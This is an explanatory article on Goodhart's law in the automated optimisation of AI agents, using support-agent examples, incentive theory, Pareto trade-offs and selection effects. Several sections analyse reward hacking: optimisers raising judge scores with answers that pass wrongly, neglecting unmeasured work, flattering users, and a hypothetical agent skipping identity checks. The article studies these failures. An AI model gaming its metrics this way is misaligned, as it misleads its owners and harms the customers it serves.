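# Goodhart's law and the trade-offs between speed, cost and quality in automated optimisation

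## What it means to optimise speed, cost and quality together

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number tends to stop being a good guide to something once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, for monetary policy. It applies directly to automated optimisation, where one piece of software repeatedly changes another to get better scores. Those scores usually cover speed, cost and how often the work is right, and a change that improves one can easily worsen the others.

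Suppose a company answers support requests with an AI agent, a language model that can look things up and take actions through software tools. The agent resolves 80% of requests correctly, and each request costs $0.50 and takes 20 seconds. A second AI system reads these conversations and proposes changes to the agent, such as rewording its instructions, switching to a cheaper model, or making fewer look-ups in the order database.

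The company is the **owner**, the person or organisation that the system serves and that sets the rules. The second AI system is the **optimiser**. The three figures are **metrics**, numbers that the owner computes from what the agent does and uses to judge it. Here, speed is the time taken to finish a request, cost is the money spent on it, and quality is the share of requests that the agent resolves correctly. The owner compares every proposed change with the **baseline**, the version now answering customers. Some metrics are also **proxies**, which stand in for something the owner wants but cannot measure directly.

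### Cost and time come from logs, quality from a stand-in

Language-model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with one price for input and another for output. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) calculates the cost of a task as the input price times the number of input tokens, plus the output price times the number of output tokens, and averages this over all tasks to get the metric. If the support agent reads 60,000 tokens per request at $5 per million and writes 8,000 at $25 per million, input costs $0.30 and output costs $0.20, which add up to the $0.50.

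Time is nearly as simple to measure once you decide when to start and stop the clock. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) times agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. The clock starts when the agent receives its instruction and stops when the agent finishes or hits a limit, so machine setup and grading do not count.

Measuring speed and cost still involves some choices. A mean of 20 seconds can come from nine requests that take 10 seconds and one that takes 110, so it helps to report the median and the slowest times as well. Results also vary a little between runs. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran one agent five times on the same 50 tasks, its mean time per task ranged from 86 to 92 seconds. Providers can also change their prices and serving speed at will.

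The cost figure also depends on what the total is divided by. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reporting both cost per attempt and cost per verified success. The support agent costs $0.50 per attempt and, since only four in five requests succeed, about $0.63 per success. The second figure is closer to what the owner cares about, but its accuracy depends on how accurately the company counts successes.

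That count is a weak measure because the owner wants customers' problems solved, and no log records whether they were. Intercom, which sells a support agent named Fin, bills a conversation as resolved when the customer gets an answer and does not ask for further help, according to a staff reply in its customer forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. That definition also counts a conversation as resolved when the customer reads a wrong answer and gives up.

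A more expensive approach is to have somebody read the conversations. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, uses language models as judges to do this. Three of the bank's operations analysts labelled a few hundred conversations for each criterion, such as whether the agent had checked the card-delivery data properly, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. An automatic procedure then tuned the judges' instructions to bring their verdicts closer to the analysts'. The paper reports accuracy for four of the tuned judges, which agreed with the analysts on between 73% and 89% of the conversations kept back for testing.

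If a judge with an error rate of that size is right 85% of the time, on good and bad answers alike, and an agent truly resolves 80% of requests, the judge passes 85% of the good answers and 15% of the bad ones, so the agent scores 71%. This understatement is fairly harmless if it is constant, because the owner mostly wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. The 15% of bad answers that pass are more worrying, because an optimiser can raise the score by producing more answers like them. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

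Nubank also surveys customers right after a conversation, asking how likely they would be to recommend the service. This score is another proxy, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human staff would raise it. The AI agent would keep the easy requests and its satisfaction score would go up, but the share of requests settled without a human, which the bank calls the self-service rate, would go down.

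Proxies can still be useful. Across successive versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent, customer satisfaction tended to be higher when the judges found lower failure rates, and the two versions with the largest drop in failures, roughly 20 to 25 percentage points, had the largest gain in satisfaction. But this pattern comes from about ten versions, built by a team of people who read failures and fixed their causes. It does not show whether the relationship would hold under an optimiser that tries hundreds of changes and keeps whichever ones the judges score well, which is roughly the situation Goodhart described.

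### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper behind the law, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they settled on the quantity of money as something they might be able to manage. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation.

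By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explained some of it. But Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for exactly those measures of money that governments had chosen as targets, according to a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). This led Goodhart to tell a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". By Goodhart's own account, this was a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deep analysis.

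The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." came later. It is from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Strathern adapted it from a sentence that Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability, had published the year before.

In Goodhart's version, the relationship between a quantity the authorities can push on and one they care about tends to collapse. Strathern's version mentions only the measure and drops the word "tend", which makes it easier to remember and to apply to exam results or hospital waiting times, but too strong if taken literally. The support agent's cost per request can be a target for years and remain a good measure of what the company pays its model provider. The failure Goodhart described is that this bill may stop being a good guide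 to something else, such as the total cost of the support service, which includes the staff who deal with customers the agent has sent away unhappy.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that a regularity can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. In the support example, the owner may have checked last year's conversations and found that a pass from the judge usually meant a satisfied customer. The check was sound, but it covered only answers that nobody had shaped to get past the judge.

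The American social scientist Donald Campbell independently arrived at a similar idea, in formulations that go back to 1969. Campbell's law states that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's illustrations is the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, police and prosecutors gave burglars lighter sentences in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. The statistic became unreliable, which is Goodhart's point, and justice got worse as well. For the owner of a support agent, an inaccurate score matters less than the harm to customers if the agent gives worse help because of the score.

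People now use "Goodhart's law" to describe several distinct ways in which optimising a metric can become useless or harmful, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

### When one version is better than another

With three metrics instead of one, "better" has to be defined, and the usual definition is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a **Pareto improvement** if it makes at least one metric better and none worse. For example, a new version of the support agent is a Pareto improvement on the baseline if its share of correct resolutions is no lower, its cost and time are no higher, and at least one of the three is strictly better. The **Pareto frontier** is the set of available versions for which no other available version is a Pareto improvement.

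Suppose the optimiser has produced three alternatives to the baseline:

| Version | Resolved correctly | Cost per request | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | $0.50 | 20 s |
| B | 84% | $0.45 | 18 s |
| C | 90% | $0.90 | 35 s |
| D | 72% | $0.15 | 8 s |

Version B is cheaper and faster than the baseline and is correct more often. An owner who cares only about these three metrics has no reason to keep the baseline, whatever weight they put on each.

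Choosing between B and C, however, involves a trade-off. Over 100 requests, C resolves six more than B but costs $45 more, or $7.50 per extra resolution, and every customer waits 17 seconds longer. C looks like good value if a failed request leads to a $15 conversation with a human and customers will put up with the wait, but probably not if the customer just clicks on a help page. The choice depends on what the owner values, which the table doesn't show. The same is true of choosing between D and either B or C.

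B, C and D therefore make up the frontier, and the baseline lies behind it. Although C is on the frontier, it costs more and takes longer than the baseline, so it is not a Pareto improvement. A version that resolved 81% at the baseline's cost and speed would be a Pareto improvement but would not reach the frontier, because B beats it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that dividing one metric by another can favour a system that is cheap but below the minimum acceptable accuracy. Cost per correct resolution, for example, is about $0.54 for B, $1.00 for C and $0.21 for D, so D ranks first by a wide margin even though it fails 28 customers in every 100. The paper recommends keeping the actual coordinates, finding the frontier, and only then applying the owner's limits, such as a minimum success rate or a maximum time. If the owner requires at least 80% correct and no more than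 30 seconds, only B remains.

Real measurements contain both kinds of comparison. Aggarwal and colleagues recorded score, time and cost for 56 agent configurations on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at its low reasoning setting, taking 127 seconds and costing $0.11 per task. At the medium setting, where the model writes out more intermediate reasoning, it got the same score in 250 seconds for $0.22, so the low setting is clearly better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% in 90 seconds for $0.53. It is 37 seconds faster than Gemini at the low setting but costs about five times as much, so choosing between them requires deciding how much the time saved is worth.

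The strict definition can also keep a version on the frontier because of a very small advantage. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting matched Gemini's 91.6% but cost $0.71, more than six times Gemini's price. It was three tenths of a second faster, so no configuration in the study beats it outright. That lead may well be noise, given how much mean times vary between runs.

A frontier also depends on the set of tasks. On OSWorld2, a harder set, moving Gemini 3.8 Flash from low to medium reasoning raised its score from 35% to 60% and increased time and cost by roughly half. An owner might gladly accept that trade, though the extra reasoning was pure waste on the easier tasks. The frontier also depends on the metric. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared agents across nine benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and cost only once when cost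 was measured in dollars, but three times out of eight when it was measured in tokens.

In Nubank's deployments with live customers, the card-delivery agent gained 37 points on customer satisfaction and 29 on self-service over earlier versions, even though improving one of these metrics can worsen the other. The original had a lot of room to improve, as it could only search a knowledge base and hand customers over to staff. The bank's product-explanation agent gained 12.3 points on satisfaction but lost 1.5 on self-service, so by the numbers alone it was not a Pareto improvement. Gupta and colleagues attribute the loss to temporary failures in calls to the language model, which may be right.

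An owner who hands this work to an optimiser faces three questions. Why does improving one metric so often worsen another, or something that nobody measures? When is that loss avoidable because some version is better all round, and when does the gain require it? What can the owner require of the optimiser in advance, and how much protection would that give? One possible requirement is the *Pareto acceptance rule*, under which the optimiser makes only changes that are Pareto improvements on the baseline.

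## How effort moves away from what is not measured

The support agent cannot use the tokens and time it spends on one part of its job for another part. If the score depends on only some parts of the job, an optimiser can raise it by moving effort there from the rest. This can happen even when the measurements are perfectly accurate and there is no cheating. Economists worked out the mechanism for human employees long before anyone applied it to AI.

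### Why a fixed salary can beat a bonus

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employer whose worker has several tasks. The employer cannot observe how the worker divides their time between tasks. It sees only noisy indicators of the results, and can tie pay to them. The worker chooses how much attention to give each task, finds extra work tiring beyond a certain point, and dislikes unpredictable pay.

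When a worker has only one task, the employer just has to balance motivation against risk, so the bonus should be smaller when the indicator is noisier. With several tasks, a bonus also affects how the worker divides attention among them. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time.

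Suppose a human support worker closes tickets and also investigates why the same problems keep coming back. The company can count closed tickets but can't measure good investigation. On a fixed salary, the worker is content to work eight hours and splits them as the manager asks. If the company adds a bonus of $1 per closed ticket, an hour of closing tickets pays more than an hour of investigating and is no more tiring, so all eight hours go to tickets. A bonus of ten cents would have the same effect. A bigger bonus might persuade the worker to add a ninth hour, but that hour would go to tickets too. If investigation is essential, the company should pay no bonus.

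This argument assumes, as Holmström and Milgrom did, that a worker will do a decent day's work without a bonus. They also considered redesigning the job. The company could pay one person a bonus to close tickets and another a salary to investigate, so that the bonus wouldn't draw time away from unmeasured work.

### The same model for an AI agent

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI. They divide the quality of an agent's work into several dimensions, only some of which the evaluation covers. Suppose the support agent's work has three dimensions: whether the answer is correct, whether it is clear, and whether it prevents the customer's next problem, for example by warning that a refund takes five days. The judge checks correctness and clarity, but nobody checks the third dimension.

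The agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as tokens and look-ups, to divide among the dimensions. More effort on a dimension gives more output, with diminishing returns. The owner attaches a true weight *w* to each dimension, and the evaluation attaches a weight *r* to each one it covers. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising total output under a set of *effective weights*:

- for a measured dimension, λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*
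- for an unmeasured dimension, (1 − λ)*w*

Here λ measures, from 0 to 1, how far the agent's behaviour follows the score rather than the owner's real aims. An agent may put some effort into unmeasured things because its earlier training made it generally helpful. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

Suppose the three dimensions are worth the same to the owner, output is the square root of effort, the budget is 1, and λ is 0.5. If the judge's weights match the owner's, the effective weights are 1 for correctness, 1 for clarity and 0.5 for warnings. At the best division of effort, moving a little from one dimension to another gains nothing. With square roots, this makes effort proportional to the square of the weight. The squares are 1, 1 and 0.25, so the effort shares are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

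| | Effort shares | Each measured output | Unmeasured output | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's ideal (λ = 0) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.155 | 1.732 |
| λ = 0.5 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 1.667 |
| Score only (λ = 1) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

At λ = 0.5 the measured total rises by 15% and the unmeasured output falls by 42%. The true total falls by only 4%, because the owner gets better and clearer answers, which partly make up for the missing warnings. Many owners could accept that. But the 4% depends on adding the outputs together. If one output is worth little without the others, so that the owner's value is the product of all three, the same shift reduces that value by 23%.

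Wang and Huang prove the general result for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. The owner always gets less than the best possible total, and an unmeasured dimension never gets more effort than it would under the owner's ideal division. The proof relies on the fixed budget. Unmeasured dimensions have the lowest effective weight relative to their true weight, so if one of them gained effort, every other dimension would have to gain too, and the total would exceed the budget.

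The mechanism can also look like a cost saving. Suppose an optimiser has to make the agent cheaper while keeping correctness and clarity at their current levels. It can stop all work on warnings, which frees a third of the budget, and leave the rest alone. Customers then get no warnings, but every metric the owner looks at is either better or unchanged.

### Predicting where the effort will go

Wang and Huang propose a *distortion index* for each dimension, its effective weight divided by its true weight. A high index suggests that the dimension gets too much effort, and a low one too little. In the example, the index is 1 for correctness and clarity and 0.5 for warnings. To calculate it, the owner would list the dimensions, get the true weights from experts or users, and estimate the effective weights by changing answers slightly and seeing how the score responds.

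They use the index to explain why chatbots flatter people. If human raters have trouble telling an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, their ratings give user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and training on those ratings pushes the model towards saying what people like to hear.

Whether a measured dimension gains effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. Wang and Huang incorrectly state that it gains effort only if its index is above 1. In the example, correctness has an index of exactly 1, and its share of effort still rises from 1/3 to 4/9. If the judge gave correctness and clarity weights of 0.9 instead of 1, their index would be 0.95 and each share would still rise to 44%.

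The index is also least informative about the unmeasured dimensions, where the owner most needs help. They all have the same index, 1 − λ, so the owner can't use it to decide which of them deserves attention first. It also covers only the dimensions that somebody thought to list.

That list grows quickly as an agent gets more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension on which the agent can do well or badly, and so does each pair of tools that interact, as when the agent uses the result of an order search to issue a refund. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools give about 33 dimensions and 20 tools give 115. With two checks per tool, the share of dimensions covered drops from roughly 60% to 35%. Wang and Huang prove that this share tends to zero as long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

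This count of dimensions doesn't reflect their importance, though. An owner might cover most of what matters by checking the few combinations that move money or change an account. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more and more tools and testing whether quality drops on things the evaluation doesn't cover, but they leave that experiment to future work.

### How a proxy can help at first and then do harm

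In the worked example, the agent starts from the owner's ideal division of effort, so optimising for the score can only make things worse. Real starting points are rarely ideal, and an owner mostly wants to know whether optimisation will make things better or worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study that question in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

In their model, the owner values several attributes of the world. More of each is better, but resources are limited. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the optimiser keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

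Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

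Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and the optimiser raises the two proxy attributes together:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy keeps rising, while the true value peaks at 20 and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each one eventually left the owner worse off than at the start.

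The turn comes from a change in what they call *sensitivity*, the value gained from an attribute per unit of resources it uses. At the start, a unit of resources spent on revenue adds seven times as much value as one spent on diversity, so the trade is worth making. By the third row the ratio is reversed, but the trade continues because the proxy doesn't include diversity.

Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is then at its minimum. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it a little and use the resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. How bad this is for the owner depends on how low the minimum is and on the starting point. In the table, the minimum is zero and the owner ends up 12% below the start. If all four attributes had started at 2, giving a true value of 8, the same final state would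 be a gain of more than three quarters.

Their second theorem covers the cases where the harm has no such limit. Choose any level of value, however low. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimisation of the proxy will take the owner below that level, whatever algorithm the optimiser uses and whichever attributes are in the proxy. This holds exactly when, for every level of value, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a *compact* set. Roughly, that means a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Three conditions together are enough to ensure it:

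- The sensitivity of each attribute falls towards zero as there is more of it.
- Value and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute.
- A unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

It therefore makes sense for a company with a support agent to ask how bad the worst unmeasured outcome could be. A curt tone does limited damage, but an agent that skips identity checks to save tokens could give a stranger access to a customer's account, and that harm would outweigh any savings.

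### Limiting the impact or revising the proxy

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to require the optimiser to keep every omitted attribute at its present level. If the proxy scores the remaining attributes as the owner would, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But this restriction can also block improvements. In the example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses up 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement cannot rise and the owner misses the whole increase from 16 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to tell an optimiser to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

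The other remedy is for the owner to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either choose a new proxy or switch the optimiser off. In the worst case this fails too, because the optimiser might wreck diversity for a negligible gain in revenue before the first check. The only safe choice would then be never to start it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimiser is efficient, which means it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as doing so improves the proxy.

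They then prove that if the proxy consists of the attributes that are currently most sensitive, small enough steps always increase the true value. In the example, the owner would let the optimiser raise revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, see that none was more worth raising than the others, and stop. That is the best possible state in this example, but revising the proxy doesn't guarantee reaching it in general. Combining the remedies does guarantee it, by having the optimiser trade the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one at each step and hold everything else constant.

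All this assumes that the owner can find out how the omitted attributes are doing at each check, even though they were omitted because they were hard to measure. A check can be much slower and more expensive than a metric, so a company could have staff read 200 conversations a month even if it couldn't have them read every one. But the proof also requires the optimiser to be slow relative to the checks. One that makes 50 changes between checks could go past the peak.

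### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang's result depends on assumptions that an owner can partly change, so their description of reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug" is too strong.

Most importantly, some things the owner values have no effect on the score. The division of effort depends on whether each valued thing moves the score by the right amount, not on the number of scores. If a single score equalled the owner's own valuation, maximising it would produce exactly the division of effort the owner wants. Wang and Huang reject the suggestion that a single judge could assess the whole conversation, because one score gives feedback along only one dimension and leaves all the others uncontrolled, but this doesn't follow. A judge that reads whole conversations can take account of missing warnings, though with some errors, but not of whether the refund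 arrived.

The budget also has to be binding, meaning that more effort for one dimension leaves less for another. Suppose the baseline agent wastes a quarter of its effort rereading the same policy page and splits the rest equally, producing an output of 0.5 on each dimension. An optimiser removes the waste and divides effort 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 as before. The true total rises from 1.5 to 1.667, but the output of warnings falls from 0.5 to 0.333. That output would rise only if the baseline agent had wasted more than two thirds of its effort. Removing waste makes it possible to improve every dimension, but an optimiser that follows the score may not use the freed effort that way.

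A measured dimension can also reach a ceiling. If correctness and clarity each couldn't go above 0.577, a third of the budget would be left over, and an agent with any concern for warnings would spend it on them. But if the owner also measures cost, the agent has a reason to save that third instead.

The models also leave out complementarity, where effort on one thing helps another. An agent that looks up an order more carefully may get the answer right and also notice a delay worth mentioning. If each unit of effort on a measured dimension did half as much for the warnings as a unit spent on them directly, the same shift in effort would reduce the warnings by 9% instead of 42%. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the distortion, but say it persists as long as some unmeasured dimension is imperfectly tied to the measured ones. In this simple case, the shift stops reducing the warnings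 only when effort on a measured dimension helps them as much as direct effort does.

Sometimes the measured result depends on the unmeasured work. A customer who gets no warning about the five days may write again on day three. If the company counts a request as resolved only when the customer doesn't come back within a week, dropping the warnings lowers the resolution rate, so optimising that rate favours keeping them. An owner can therefore reduce the distortion by measuring later, after the neglected work has had time to affect the result.

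### Programmers told to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

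The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself seems to have had little direct effect, since output barely changed when it was issued. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools, and kept rising with use. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so people were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

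Code review, which the target didn't cover, came under strain. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

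Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review grew roughly ninefold, while the number with a written human comment grew by about two thirds. Unlike in the fixed-budget models, reviewers did more careful work in total than before, but output grew faster.

Cost wasn't part of the target either, and the company had set no limits on the use of AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and more than tenfold per pull request.

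It is less clear whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they call it a coarse proxy that misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before undoing it, and fewer people were now reading the code, so some faults may have gone unnoticed.

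The study can't establish that the target caused the decline in review, because the AI tools spread at the same time. A similar pattern exists in open-source projects, which had no shared target of doubling output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories and found that human review generally fell as signs of automation increased. Pull requests with traces of AI typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it.

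*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared how much code developers wrote with how much software they released, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40% with autocomplete tools, by 140% once interactive coding agents were added, and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. In MIT Sloan's account of the study, the 180% increase in coding activity came with 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. App marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

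Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. At that elasticity, if the two counted equally at the start and human effort stayed the same, even unlimited AI effort could raise output by only about 26%.

The gap between commits and releases shows how misleading a metric from early in the process can be. A manager who judged the tools by commits would think output had nearly tripled. The gap isn't a case of people gaming a metric, because these developers weren't all working towards a target for commits.

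### Simpler metrics for narrower jobs

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames recent misbehaviour by AI agents on training that relentlessly optimises for imperfect metrics, such as user approval and task completion. AI companies also adjust one large model for task after task, and Acemoglu suspects that each adjustment may distort the model's behaviour on other tasks, though he says it is impossible to know for sure. He proposes simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

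The simpler metric and the narrower job have to be adopted together, because in Wang and Huang's model a metric that covers fewer dimensions makes the distortion worse if the job stays the same. A narrower job has fewer dimensions for the metric to miss. For an agent that only issues refunds, the company could check whether the right amount reached the right customer within five days. That simple metric covers most of what matters, but no such metric exists for an agent that handles every kind of request. Splitting the work this way resembles the job redesign that Holmström and Milgrom recommended for human workers.

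The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, objects that keeping AI within safe domains is "basically anti-experimentation". He thinks it would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few, and that it would have prevented most of today's uses of AI. He would rather deal with the problems after they appear, as people have learned to do with each other's distortions.

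That is a good argument against restricting a whole industry. It is weaker against one company that gives its refund agent a narrow job, since the company can still experiment elsewhere. Dealing with problems afterwards also requires somebody to notice them. A customer whose refund went to the wrong account will complain, but one who got a wrong answer may just give up.

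## How selecting the best score overstates gains and harms other metrics

An optimiser can also do harm just by trying many changes and keeping the one with the best score, even if no effort shifts between tasks and nobody intends to game the metric. The best of many scores is usually partly due to luck, so it overstates the real gain. If changes that improve one metric tend to worsen another, the chosen change probably worsens the other metric too.

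### The best of 100 changes

Suppose the optimiser proposes 100 changes to the support agent and measures how much time each one saves. The true savings are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 second. Each measurement has a random error, also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 second. The optimiser keeps the change that appears to save the most time.

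A measured effect is a true effect plus an error. If the two are independent, their variances add up to 2, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 seconds. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to save 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 seconds. True effects and errors have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of that figure, and the winner's true saving is about 1.8 seconds.

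Now suppose that each change also alters the share of requests resolved correctly, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that true time savings and true quality effects have a correlation of −0.5. On average, a change then lowers quality by half a percentage point for every second it truly saves, so the winner lowers it by about 0.9 points. The winner reduces quality about four times in five, compared with half the time for a change picked at random from the 100.

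*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the general version of the first two lines below, a form of the breeder's equation from genetics. The third line adds the correlation with another metric.

- apparent gain = κ√(*s*² + *e*²)
- true gain = apparent gain × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)
- average effect on the other metric = true gain × ρ*q* / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *e* that of the errors. κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, *q* is the standard deviation of the true effects on the other metric, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of true effects. In the example, only κ depends on how many changes the optimiser tries:

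| Changes tried | Apparent saving | True saving | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 s | 1.1 s | −0.5 points |
| 100 | 3.5 s | 1.8 s | −0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.6 s | 2.3 s | −1.1 points |

More accurate timing would correct the overstatement but increase the damage to quality. With no timing error, the best of 100 changes would save 2.5 seconds and lower quality by about 1.3 points.

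Hu and Tang tested the arithmetic on language models that rewrote their own instructions. Each model wrote four new versions at a time and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small test. Hu and Tang used a separate set of 600 questions to get a good estimate of the true effect. For changes accepted in the first round, the small test overstated the gain by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The predicted overstatements were 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points. The predictions were off by several points on individual tasks, so they are more useful for anticipating the size of the problem than for correcting a particular score.

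If the timing error has a standard deviation of 1 second, a change that adds 1 second has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, it appears to save about half a second on average. A good score is even less trustworthy after the first round, because only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements.

Selection can also produce an apparent gain where none exists. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two systems with identical true performance and reports each one's best variant. Choosing the best of 3 variants inflated the score by 1.5 points, and choosing the best of 50 inflated it by 4.0. The second inflation is about 2.7 times the first, which matches the ratio of the expected maxima (κ is 0.85 for 3 draws and 2.25 for 50).

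### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. The example above is the *regressional* kind, in which anyone who selects by an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. No inexact metric can avoid this, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to overcome, because the owner can allow for it with Bayesian reasoning. Here the owner would halve every measured saving. This corrects the estimate of the winner's effect but doesn't find a better winner, since the scores keep the same order.

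An *extremal* effect occurs when optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose the company uses the agent's bill per request as a proxy for the total cost of support. While the bill varied between $0.40 and $0.60, a cheaper agent meant cheaper support. The optimiser then finds a version that costs $0.05 because it never looks up the order, and customers turn to human staff at $15 a conversation. This may happen because the owner fitted too simple a relationship to a narrow range of data, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point.

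A *causal* effect occurs when an optimiser changes something that is only correlated with the goal. In the company's logs, quick conversations are more often resolved correctly, because easy requests are both quick to answer and easy to get right. The company measured this correlation accurately, but speed does not cause correct answers. If the optimiser cuts every conversation off at ten seconds, average time falls but the hard requests are no easier to resolve.

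In an *adversarial* effect, someone with different aims exploits the owner's choice of metric. Suppose five vendors offer support agents and know that the company will buy whichever one its AI judge scores highest. One vendor tunes its agent's wording to score well with that judge. The company then picks that agent, so its own selection process serves the vendor's aims. Manheim and Garrabrant also count cases where the owner creates the motive by paying for the score, as in the story of colonial officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to farm them.

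Only the adversarial kind needs a second party with its own goals. The four kinds often occur together, and it can be hard to tell which one caused a bad result.

### When trying more changes stops helping

In the timing example, trying more changes always raises the true saving, though the apparent saving rises faster. This holds only if very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose one change in 1,000 triggers a logging fault that makes it look 20 seconds faster, whatever its true effect. If the optimiser tries 100 changes, it selects one affected by the fault about 10% of the time, and the average true saving drops from 1.8 seconds to 1.6. If it tries 1,000, it selects an affected one 63% of the time, and the average drops from 2.3 seconds to about 1.0, slightly less than it would get by trying only 10.

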